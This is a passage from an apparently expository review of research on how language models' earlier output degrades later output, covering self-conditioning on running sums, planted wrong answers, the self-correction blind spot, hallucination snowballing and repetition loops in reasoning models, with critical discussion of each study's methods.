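Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is easy at every step. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole-number value from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds its value to a running total and replies with the result. If the first two words are "alone" (46) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 46 and then −18. The dictionary stays in the model's context and the user supplies the words, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

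All but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models did lookup and addition almost perfectly when each was tested separately, so neither was the difficulty. Sinha and colleagues also scored turn accuracy, which is whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. One mistake therefore doesn't automatically lower the later scores, but turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

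It could have fallen because the conversation was getting long or because it contained more and more wrong totals. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with a history in which they chose the share of errors, and then looked at turn 100. With an error-free history, any fall since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy is lower still after an equally long history with errors in it, the errors caused the difference. Suppose a model scores 99% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history that is half wrong. Length then accounts for 9 points and self-conditioning for 30. (These numbers are invented.)

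| Models | Accuracy at turn 100, error-free history | Effect of a higher share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma3 up to 32 billion parameters, no thinking | Below turn 1, but better in larger models | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no thinking | Nearly perfect | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Qwen3 with thinking | Stable | None, even if every earlier reply is wrong |

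Larger models therefore handle length well but still do worse when their earlier output contains errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals acts as a set of examples, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

A steep fall after a heavily edited history can still mean a modest effect in an ordinary run. Suppose the chance of an error is a + bf, where f is the share of earlier replies that are wrong. In a long run, f settles where f = a + bf, so

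$$f=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

If a is 2% and b is 0.5, a history consisting entirely of errors raises the chance of another error to 52%. But an unedited run starts without errors and settles at an error rate of 4%, twice what it would be without self-conditioning. The error rate rises sharply only as b approaches 1.

In thinking mode, a model writes a chain of thought before each reply, and the program then deletes it from the history. Sinha and colleagues offer two reasons why thinking mode might remove self-conditioning. First, these models have had reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Second, each turn starts without the old reasoning, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Writing out steps is not enough by itself, because Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, with reasoning also included in the history, still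 did worse after histories with more errors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of deleting the reasoning.

Telling models to check and, if necessary, recalculate the previous total before each reply had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Trimming the history worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for more turns when given only the most recent ones, and the fewer it was given, the better it did. Trimming suits a running sum, where only the last total matters, but wouldn't suit a task that depends on details from much earlier turns. It also shortens the text, so this test can't show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

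Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a text-based household game. Nobody edited these histories, so the agents could also have repeated failed steps because the tasks were hard from the start.

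They also measured how many words a thinking model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, the maximum was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are from an earlier generation, and METR's time horizons have since grown many times over.

### Errors that persist without multiplying

Self-conditioning means that old errors make new ones more likely. An old error can also persist. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated several kinds of failure by giving a 400-step bookkeeping task to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, run without thinking. Each message contains a record with a short code and two numbers. The model must reply with a count of the records so far, the code and the sum of the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead of the code and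 sum. Its replies stay in the history unedited.

Over 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong, and addition errors stayed rare throughout. The chance per step of a first error in handling duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, partly because only the later steps can contain repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier. To check whether earlier errors also contributed, Serval counted only steps with no error of any kind before them, and found 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. Self-conditioning can't explain a rise when the history contains no errors, but this comparison rests on only eight errors.

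Serval then planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's replies in the history, at about step 100. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number, and none had returned to the right one 20 steps later. The error did not make the model worse at counting, because it still added one each time, and its later replies would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy. The model was arguably following instructions, since its task was to carry the previous value forward. When Serval put the true count before every message as a reminder, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

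Text that contained no error could also cause counting errors. A block of irrelevant prose and codes before each message led to a wrong count in all 20 runs but affected addition much less. In a shorter follow-up of 200 steps, the same block caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. With an exact reminder before each message, no runs had errors, while 19 did with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first error, 5 never returned to the right count and only 4 stayed right from then until the end.

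Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but broke the count in every run. These results come from one small model and a very simple counter, but they show that an overall success rate is a poor guide to what went wrong, because the same extra text can improve one part of a task and ruin another.

### Newer models with wrong answers in view

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as the model's reply, and repeated this up to five times without any objection from the user. Then they asked the question again. On coding problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, five wrong replies cut accuracy by 36% on average. On geometry problems, wrong earlier replies cut it by 37%. Wrong suggestions from the user cut accuracy by 45%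 on the coding problems and 39% on the geometry problems.

Accuracy on the geometry problems fell in all three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking switched on. So the protection that thinking gave in the running-sum task doesn't extend to every task. One likely reason is that each turn of the running sum requires a new number, whereas here the model can copy an existing answer to the same question.

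Seven small open models often copied planted errors. On a hard science test with four options per question, a wrong answer picked at random would match the planted one a third of the time. After ten planted errors, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. More repetition lowered accuracy further. In three of the models, tested on six sets of questions, one planted error reduced accuracy by 10% to 42% and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. A model's accuracy on a question without planted errors did little to predict whether it would resist them.

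Earlier replies also affected the opinions that models gave. Nam and colleagues had the three commercial models answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. With no earlier answer in the conversation, fewer than 5% of replies departed from a model's usual position. This rose to 28% when the opposite position appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and to 18% when the user held it. A tendency to flatter the user can't explain the 28% figure.

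### An answer that tilts the next question

An earlier answer can affect a later one even if it isn't wrong and the two answer different questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of different yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong instructed each model to answer like an adult taking an opinion survey, wrote its first answer for it, Yes in one version and No in the other, and recorded the probabilities of its second answer. The two conversations differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

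Armstrong calls the size of the shift the coupling, written κ:

$$\kappa=\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{first answer Yes})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{first answer Yes})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{first answer No})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{first answer No})}$$

If the second answer is Yes 60% of the time after a Yes and 50% of the time after a No, the coupling is 0.41. It is negative if a first Yes makes a second Yes less likely. Over 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 subjects, changing the first answer, a single token, moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

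The shift often went the opposite way. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in only 19% of pairs. Logical consistency can explain some negative shifts, since anyone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But it can't explain the results for one version of Qwen3-4B. On the same questions, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent and in 81% when the instructions described a helpful assistant.

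Armstrong also looked for the effect in the models' activations. For each question, the difference between a model's activations after Yes and after No defines a direction, and the directions for different questions overlapped substantially. Removing the component of the activations along one shared direction, across a band of layers, left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing the component along a random direction left at least 75%.

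Armstrong also tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Copying the outputs of the ten most influential heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation reproduced the full coupling or more in the base models and the three smallest instruction-trained ones. In the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, it reproduced only 28% to 40%, so the coupling depends on more heads in larger models. Disabling the ten heads in the small models reversed the coupling and left it at 15% to 36% of its original size, because the remaining heads push in the opposite direction.

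Besides recording the earlier answer, the shared direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no. Even with the gentlest version of the erasure, two Qwen3 models kept their usual answer to only 60% and 66% of questions asked on their own.

### The same mistake in the user's text

Nam and colleagues found that wrong answers did similar damage whether they appeared as the model's replies or as the user's suggestions. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a large difference between mistakes in the reply the model was still writing and the same mistakes in the user's message. The model either continues an answer that begins with the mistake or writes a fresh reply to a user who made it. The mistake might be the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, for example. In Tsui's illustration, the model ends its answer without comment when the mistake is its own, but politely corrects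 the user.

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{mistake in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{mistake in the user's text})}$$

The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when a mistake is in its own output rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open non-thinking models, on questions from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, which still accepted prefilled answers, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models could evidently recognise many of these mistakes, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

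However, the comparison changes the mistake's position as well as its apparent author. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can naturally stop after stating its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that much of the problem is a failure to start checking. With "Wait", Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in thinking mode without the extra word.

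Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

A mistake in the middle of an argument gives the model more reason to continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in a model's chain of thought. The model openly corrected 26.9% of the errors, carried 27.8% through to a wrong answer, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the other 45.3% of cases. These shares depend on the classification method. They come from a judge model, whereas simple rules had put the share carried through at 43.0%.

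### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Results from He and colleagues show that a planted error can have a much larger effect if it is one the model would hardly ever make. A model-written prefix changed the BLEU score by a fraction of a percent, while shuffled human text lowered it by about 6% to 9%. Since the model doesn't write shuffled text, an experiment that tested only such text would exaggerate the harm done by the model's own errors.

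Planted errors also tend to fall on questions the model can answer, unlike its own errors, which fall mostly on questions it finds hard. Tsui planted errors for this reason, to rule out ignorance as the cause, and says that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. A further test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When an error was moved into the user's message, the model corrected it in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so it had the knowledge to catch at least that share. The test can't show whether the rest reflect ignorance or a failure to check.

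Making planted errors resemble real ones doesn't fully solve the problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a generator whose planted errors included over 95% of the mistakes the models made themselves. Models trained to correct the planted errors still did not reliably correct their own. A mistake counted as included if it appeared at least once in 10,000 samples, so the generator may produce the models' usual mistakes only rarely.

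Nam and colleagues used more realistic errors in their coding test. They sampled each model's answers and planted its most common mistake in the conversation history. Accuracy still fell, so the harm isn't limited to errors that a model would never make. But the histories repeated the mistake up to five times without the user objecting, and a person whose code keeps failing would usually point that out.

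## Measurements of false statements that follow false statements

Planted mistakes can be unrealistic, so some researchers wait for a model to make up a false statement of its own, called a hallucination, and examine what it writes next. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term hallucination snowballing for cases where a model supports an early mistake with further false claims. The model can identify these further claims as false when asked about them separately.

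### A wrong answer and the false reason for it

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (always yes)
- whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college (always no)
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities (always no).

The number and flight questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always gave a yes or no as their first token, so that answer was close to a guess. On average, ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%, and both always went on to justify their wrong answers.

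GPT-4 said that 9791 is not prime because it equals 13 × 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. In a new conversation, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13, and then whether it is divisible by 751. It correctly answered no both times. In similar checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims from its own explanations and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

If GPT-4 had simply not known whether 13 divides 9791, it would probably have done badly on the separate question too. That question was asked in a new conversation, without the opening "No". After that word, a coherent answer needs a factorisation, but 9791 is prime, so any factorisation into smaller numbers is false. Ignorance can therefore explain the wrong first answer, but the first answer is the more likely cause of the false product.

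The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, which rejected 97% of the non-existent flights in its answers but only 37% of the false factors. The check also covers only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. And the questions were designed so that wrong answers would come with easily checked reasons. The models Tsui tested detected far fewer of their own uncorrected errors.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama-2-70B, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. Random sampling and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once, made little difference. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step cut its error rate from 83% to 4%, because it could work through the problem before answering. But even with that instruction, GPT-4 and ChatGPT got more than half of the questions wrong when each question combined three problems.

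### Changing the first false fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested how a first mistake affects the rest of an answer. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and kept 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced that fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

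Replacing the first mistake with a different wrong fact left 61% of answers without a later error, compared with 55% for the correct fact, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the question directly, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the first mistake rarely displaced a correct answer they could otherwise give. Part of the improvement may also come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers, since all of them already contained a claim built on the wrong fact and almost any new continuation was likely to look better.

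*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes false statements to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For obscure subjects, these causes could explain the later false claims as well as the first, even if earlier false claims don't make later ones more likely.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that false statements in biographies by GPT-4o had very little effect on the accuracy of later statements. They falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model write the rest. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unedited biographies, an error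 was weakly correlated with an error in the next fact (about 0.1) but not with errors in later facts.

Longer biographies were still less accurate, with about 5.5% of facts wrong at 100 words and 9.5% at 500. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. In support of this, 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's career, were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than 200 words on each of two topics.

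Early falsehoods may do the most harm when later text has to support them. A model that claims a prime number isn't prime can't give a true justification, but the rest of a biography can still be true if the birthday is wrong.

### Do larger models get worse faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger language models are less reliable because their hallucinations snowball faster. Eleven open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters wrote biographies and other factual texts, without a chain of thought. Claude then split each text into claims and checked them, using web search for most of the texts. For each model, Chakrabarti fitted the odds that a claim is supported:

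$$\ln\frac{P(\text{supported})}{P(\text{unsupported})}=a-\beta t+u$$

Here t is the claim's position, from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end, u allows some answers to be harder than others, and β measures how quickly accuracy declines. These are the results for biographies, with the final rate calculated from the starting rate and the relative rise:

| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | β |
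|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 1.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44.1% | 62.9% | 72% | 1.17 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 28.3% | 24.5% | 35% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.4% | 35.1% | 94% | 1.89 |
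| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.6% | 52.6% | 54% | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.4% | 174.2% | 29% | 1.23 |

Chakrabarti's main claim is that this decline within an answer grows with model size, by up to 39 times. That figure is the 229.6% rise for Qwen3-32B divided by the 5.8% rise for Qwen3-1.7B. But if 90% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that share can rise by at most 11% in relative terms. For the smallest model, which starts at 97%, the limit is 3%. The largest Qwen3 model is still far more accurate at the end of a biography than the smallest one is at the start.

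The coefficient β doesn't have this ceiling. It only doubled between the same two models, from 0.82 to 1.65, and in the Llama family it was lower for the largest model than for the smallest. On a second set of questions, covering many subjects, β was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, and rose from 0.40 to 1.14 in Qwen3. This is some evidence that larger models decline faster within an answer, but they are not less reliable overall. About 35% of Qwen3-32B's claims in the biographies were unsupported, compared with 91% of Qwen3-0.6B's.

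The order in which models state facts could also explain a faster decline, without snowballing. If models tend to state the facts they know best first, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, a larger model has more of these facts to start with, so its accuracy can drop further.

### One unsupported claim after another

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. The relative risk is the chance that a claim is unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, divided by the chance that it is unsupported if the previous claim was supported. These figures include only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the influence of hard topics.

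| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with model size, but the smallest model's baseline of 74% again limited its result, this time to at most 1.35. In the other three models, an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rises because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after supported ones. With greedy decoding on a smaller set of 32 prompts, the relative risk was highest for the 4B model, at 2.14, and was 1.79 for the 14B model.

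Leaving out the answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong doesn't make the remaining ones equally hard. A model that gets 20% of claims wrong on half of its topics and 60% wrong on the other half would have a relative risk of 1.5, close to the measured values, even if its earlier claims had no effect on later ones. This would be another example of Heckman's spurious state dependence. The correlation of 0.1 in Zhao and colleagues' biographies is better evidence of a link between neighbouring claims, because they compared each biography with its own average.

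### A stronger model as referee

Chakrabarti's explanation for the decline depends on comparing each model with a larger one, usually from the same family. For a possible next token x, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x)=\ln p_{\text{model}}(x)-\ln p_{\text{referee}}(x)$$

Let μ be the average of δ over the tokens the model might sample. The average squared disagreement then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mu^2+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

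Chakrabarti calls μ² the bias and the variance the risk. Suppose a model gives Leeds and York a probability of 0.5 each as a person's birthplace, and the referee gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The disagreements are −0.47 and 0.92, and their average, μ, is 0.22. The average squared disagreement is 0.53, of which 0.05 is bias and 0.48 is variance.

With Qwen3-32B as the referee, the variance made up 31% of the total for the 1.7B model and 49% for the 14B model. Chakrabarti takes this as a sign that larger models' errors increasingly come from risk. But both parts of the total were smaller in larger models, and the variance's share should rise whenever a model gets close enough to its referee. This is because μ is about half the variance when the distributions are similar, so μ² shrinks much faster than the variance as they get closer. In the birthplace example, the variance is 67% of the total if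 the referee's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, 91% if they are 0.8 and 0.2, and 99% if they are 0.6 and 0.4.

Disagreement with a stronger model is also only a rough guide to truth. If both models have learned the same mistake, they will agree on it. A score based on this disagreement ranked an unsupported token above a supported one 68% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Claude's labels are a further source of error, since Chakrabarti did not have people check a sample of them. Zhao and colleagues compared three other automatic fact-checkers with human judges and found agreement of 70%, 84% and 89%. A checker is likely to mark an obscure but true claim as unsupported if it can't find a source. If later claims are more obscure, this alone would make answers seem to become less accurate as they go on.

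Chakrabarti then tried to reduce the variance during generation. Whenever the model gave the referee's favourite token an unusually low probability, a program changed the model's probabilities over a window of two tokens:

$$q(x)\propto p_{\text{model}}(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2+\nu\delta(x)}$$

The λ term makes tokens less likely if their disagreement is far from the average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. With the best settings, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models. It fell from 22% to 9% for Qwen3-14B and from 61% to 39% for OLMo-3-7B.

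The Qwen and OLMo results come from only about 20 starting answers per model, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti calls the reductions a ceiling, because a deployed system would not normally have a stronger model running alongside it. Attempts to increase the variance did not help in the Qwen and OLMo models, so disturbing the text is not enough by itself. But the program acted on 16 to 48 of the roughly 250 tokens in each answer, and used the referee's probabilities each time. It could have blocked later false claims directly, so the reduction doesn't show that the first false claim caused the later ones.

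A narrower test changed only the text between two consecutive unsupported claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But Chakrabarti chose pairs whose second claim was already unsupported, so some of those claims would have disappeared in any rerun. For Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% to 39%, but half of the claims that follow an unsupported one in that model's mixed answers are supported even without the intervention.

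### Why uncertainty detectors react less to later claims

Many hallucination detectors look for signs that the model is unsure. A simple measure is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is zero if one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. In four Qwen3 models, entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim, and half of that increase disappeared within one token. The increase in disagreement with the referee, measured as the square root of the variance, took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Chakrabarti concludes that the risk continues after a model's own probabilities stop showing it. But the extra disagreement was also mostly gone after about 15 tokens, and in all four models entropy settled at a larger percentage above its earlier level than disagreement did.

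Semantic entropy compares meanings instead of single tokens. The detector samples several answers to the same request, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. Chakrabarti used 25 answers per prompt, and another model judged whether each one supported a given claim, contradicted it or did neither. The average score was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims directly after the first unsupported claim than for the first one. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also far more later claims (10,900) than first ones (2,858).

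A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore miss more of the later unsupported claims. But these scores cover only unsupported claims. If supported claims also score lower later in an answer, a threshold that falls with position could catch some of the claims that a fixed one misses.

A low score may not mean that the model is confident, either. If 24 of the 25 answers never mention a claim and one supports it, the score is 0.168, because nearly all the answers fall into the same group. A detector could treat that lack of support as a warning sign. The 25 answers were also fresh responses to the original prompt, so most did not contain the first false claim. An experimenter would have to generate the 25 continuations from the point just after that claim to find out whether it makes the model more certain of the next one.

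## Repetition loops in experiments and in open models

In a repetition loop, a model gets stuck repeating the same words or steps. A program can find such loops by comparing strings, without checking facts, so researchers can count them more reliably than false claims.

### Probable text and repeated text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that searching for the most probable continuation works badly for open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large the start of a news report about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, the model repeatedly wrote the name of a Mexican university. When it sampled freely from its own probabilities, it didn't loop, but it wrote nonsense about Bolivian cattle. The text from beam search was predictable almost throughout, unlike human writing, which mixes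 predictable words with surprising ones.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.9, and draws from that set. This excludes the thousands of improbable tokens that make sampling from the full distribution incoherent.

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating sentences by hand. They took a model with 750 million parameters, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. They tracked three quantities:

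- the average probability of the tokens in the nth copy
- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first copy
- the share that were more probable than before and also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

All three rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Even strings of random tokens showed the effect, but real sentences reached high values sooner. The values rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding tends to produce.

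The experimenters wrote the repetitions themselves, so a hard question or an odd topic can't explain the rise. The effect persists in later models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven open models trained to follow instructions passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the typical odds in favour of the next repeated token were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. But neither experiment shows how often a model starts to repeat itself on its own.

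### Repetition in the training data

People hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, the rate was 0.02%. Models must therefore have learned to repeat sentences from something else, and *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) argues that they learned it from ordinary, harmless repetition of words and phrases. An article about generals mentions generals many times, and a model that learns to copy earlier words predicts the article better.

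Their measure is the share of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair:

$$\text{rep-2}=1-\frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{number of word pairs}}$$

In "The cat saw the cat", one of the four word pairs repeats an earlier one, so the score is 25%. Li and colleagues sorted the texts in five collections by this score, cut each collection into six parts and trained a copy of GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models repeated themselves over ten times as much as their training text did.

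Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so in a second experiment Li and colleagues kept the data the same and hid repeated phrases from the model's attention 60% of the time during training. On Wikipedia text, the repetition score of the model's greedy output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%, compared with 3.6% for human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words only lowered it to 38.3%. This is good evidence that learning from repetition causes much of the problem. However, hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 22.0 to 28.3.

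Li and colleagues present their account as more fundamental than self-reinforcement, which they call a by-product of training on repetitive text. The two accounts are compatible. Training data can explain why models copy at all and why some copy more than others. The copied text still has to come from the prefix, and self-reinforcement explains why a model that has copied a sentence a few times is so likely to keep repeating it.

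### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data and larger models made loops less common, but loops returned with models that write long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

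The criterion is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. Requiring only 10 occurrences of a 10-token string would have raised the share of QwQ-32B answers counted as looping from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read answers that only this looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as calculations that reused one expression. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) is even stricter, counting a persistent loop only if the answer also reaches the length limit.

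Every model looped at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more:

| Models | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% (the teacher) |

The second row is more informative. OpenThinker3 was made by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from text written by a larger teacher. A student that learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly from that text would loop as rarely as the teacher, so repetition in the text can't by itself explain why the students loop more. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

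How often a model loops also depends on the difficulty of the problem. When the problems were ranked by accuracy at temperature 0.8, OpenThinker3-1.5B, run at temperature 0, looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easier problems. They often found the solution and then got stuck announcing that they would now present it, which happened more often on problems they could solve.

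In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a repetitive prefix alone didn't force a loop. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was working on a problem about pairing up twelve letters and kept restating that the letters in each pair go in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to identify the ones that contained a useful insight. GPT-5 identified 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

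### An easy step back and a hard step forward

To find out how errors in learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues first considered a student model that learns from a teacher. At some point in its reasoning, the teacher goes back to the start with probability p and takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p. Going back is easy to learn because it is always the same action. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student can't distinguish it from n − 1 other candidates.

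Let p be 0.3 and n be 5. Out of 100 training examples, 30 go back, and 70 go forward, with 14 taking each of the five possible steps. A student that can't tell these examples apart fits them best by matching the overall frequencies:

$$P(\text{back})=p=0.30,\qquad P(\text{each forward step})=\frac{1-p}{n}=\frac{0.70}{5}=0.14$$

The teacher's most probable action is to go forward, but the student's is to go back. With greedy decoding, the student therefore goes back every time it reaches this point. Even three candidates would be enough to cause this, because 0.70 divided by 3 is less than 0.30.

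Raising the temperature makes the student go back less often. By the formula for temperature, it goes back 90% of the time at T = 0.2, 48% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 1. At T = 1 it goes back as often as the teacher, but it picks the correct forward step only 14% of the time, compared with the teacher's 70%.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped maze, with five arms and a separate starting point just before the centre. The training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained model mostly went back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, compared with the 20% expected from picking an arm at random. The loops disappeared in a maze with shorter arms, where the model could learn the right first step.

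They also trained a model on routes that sometimes explored a wrong arm. At temperature 1, this model reached the goal in 72% of mazes but took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe temperature as a stopgap that doesn't fix the errors in learning.

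### Making the same mistake again

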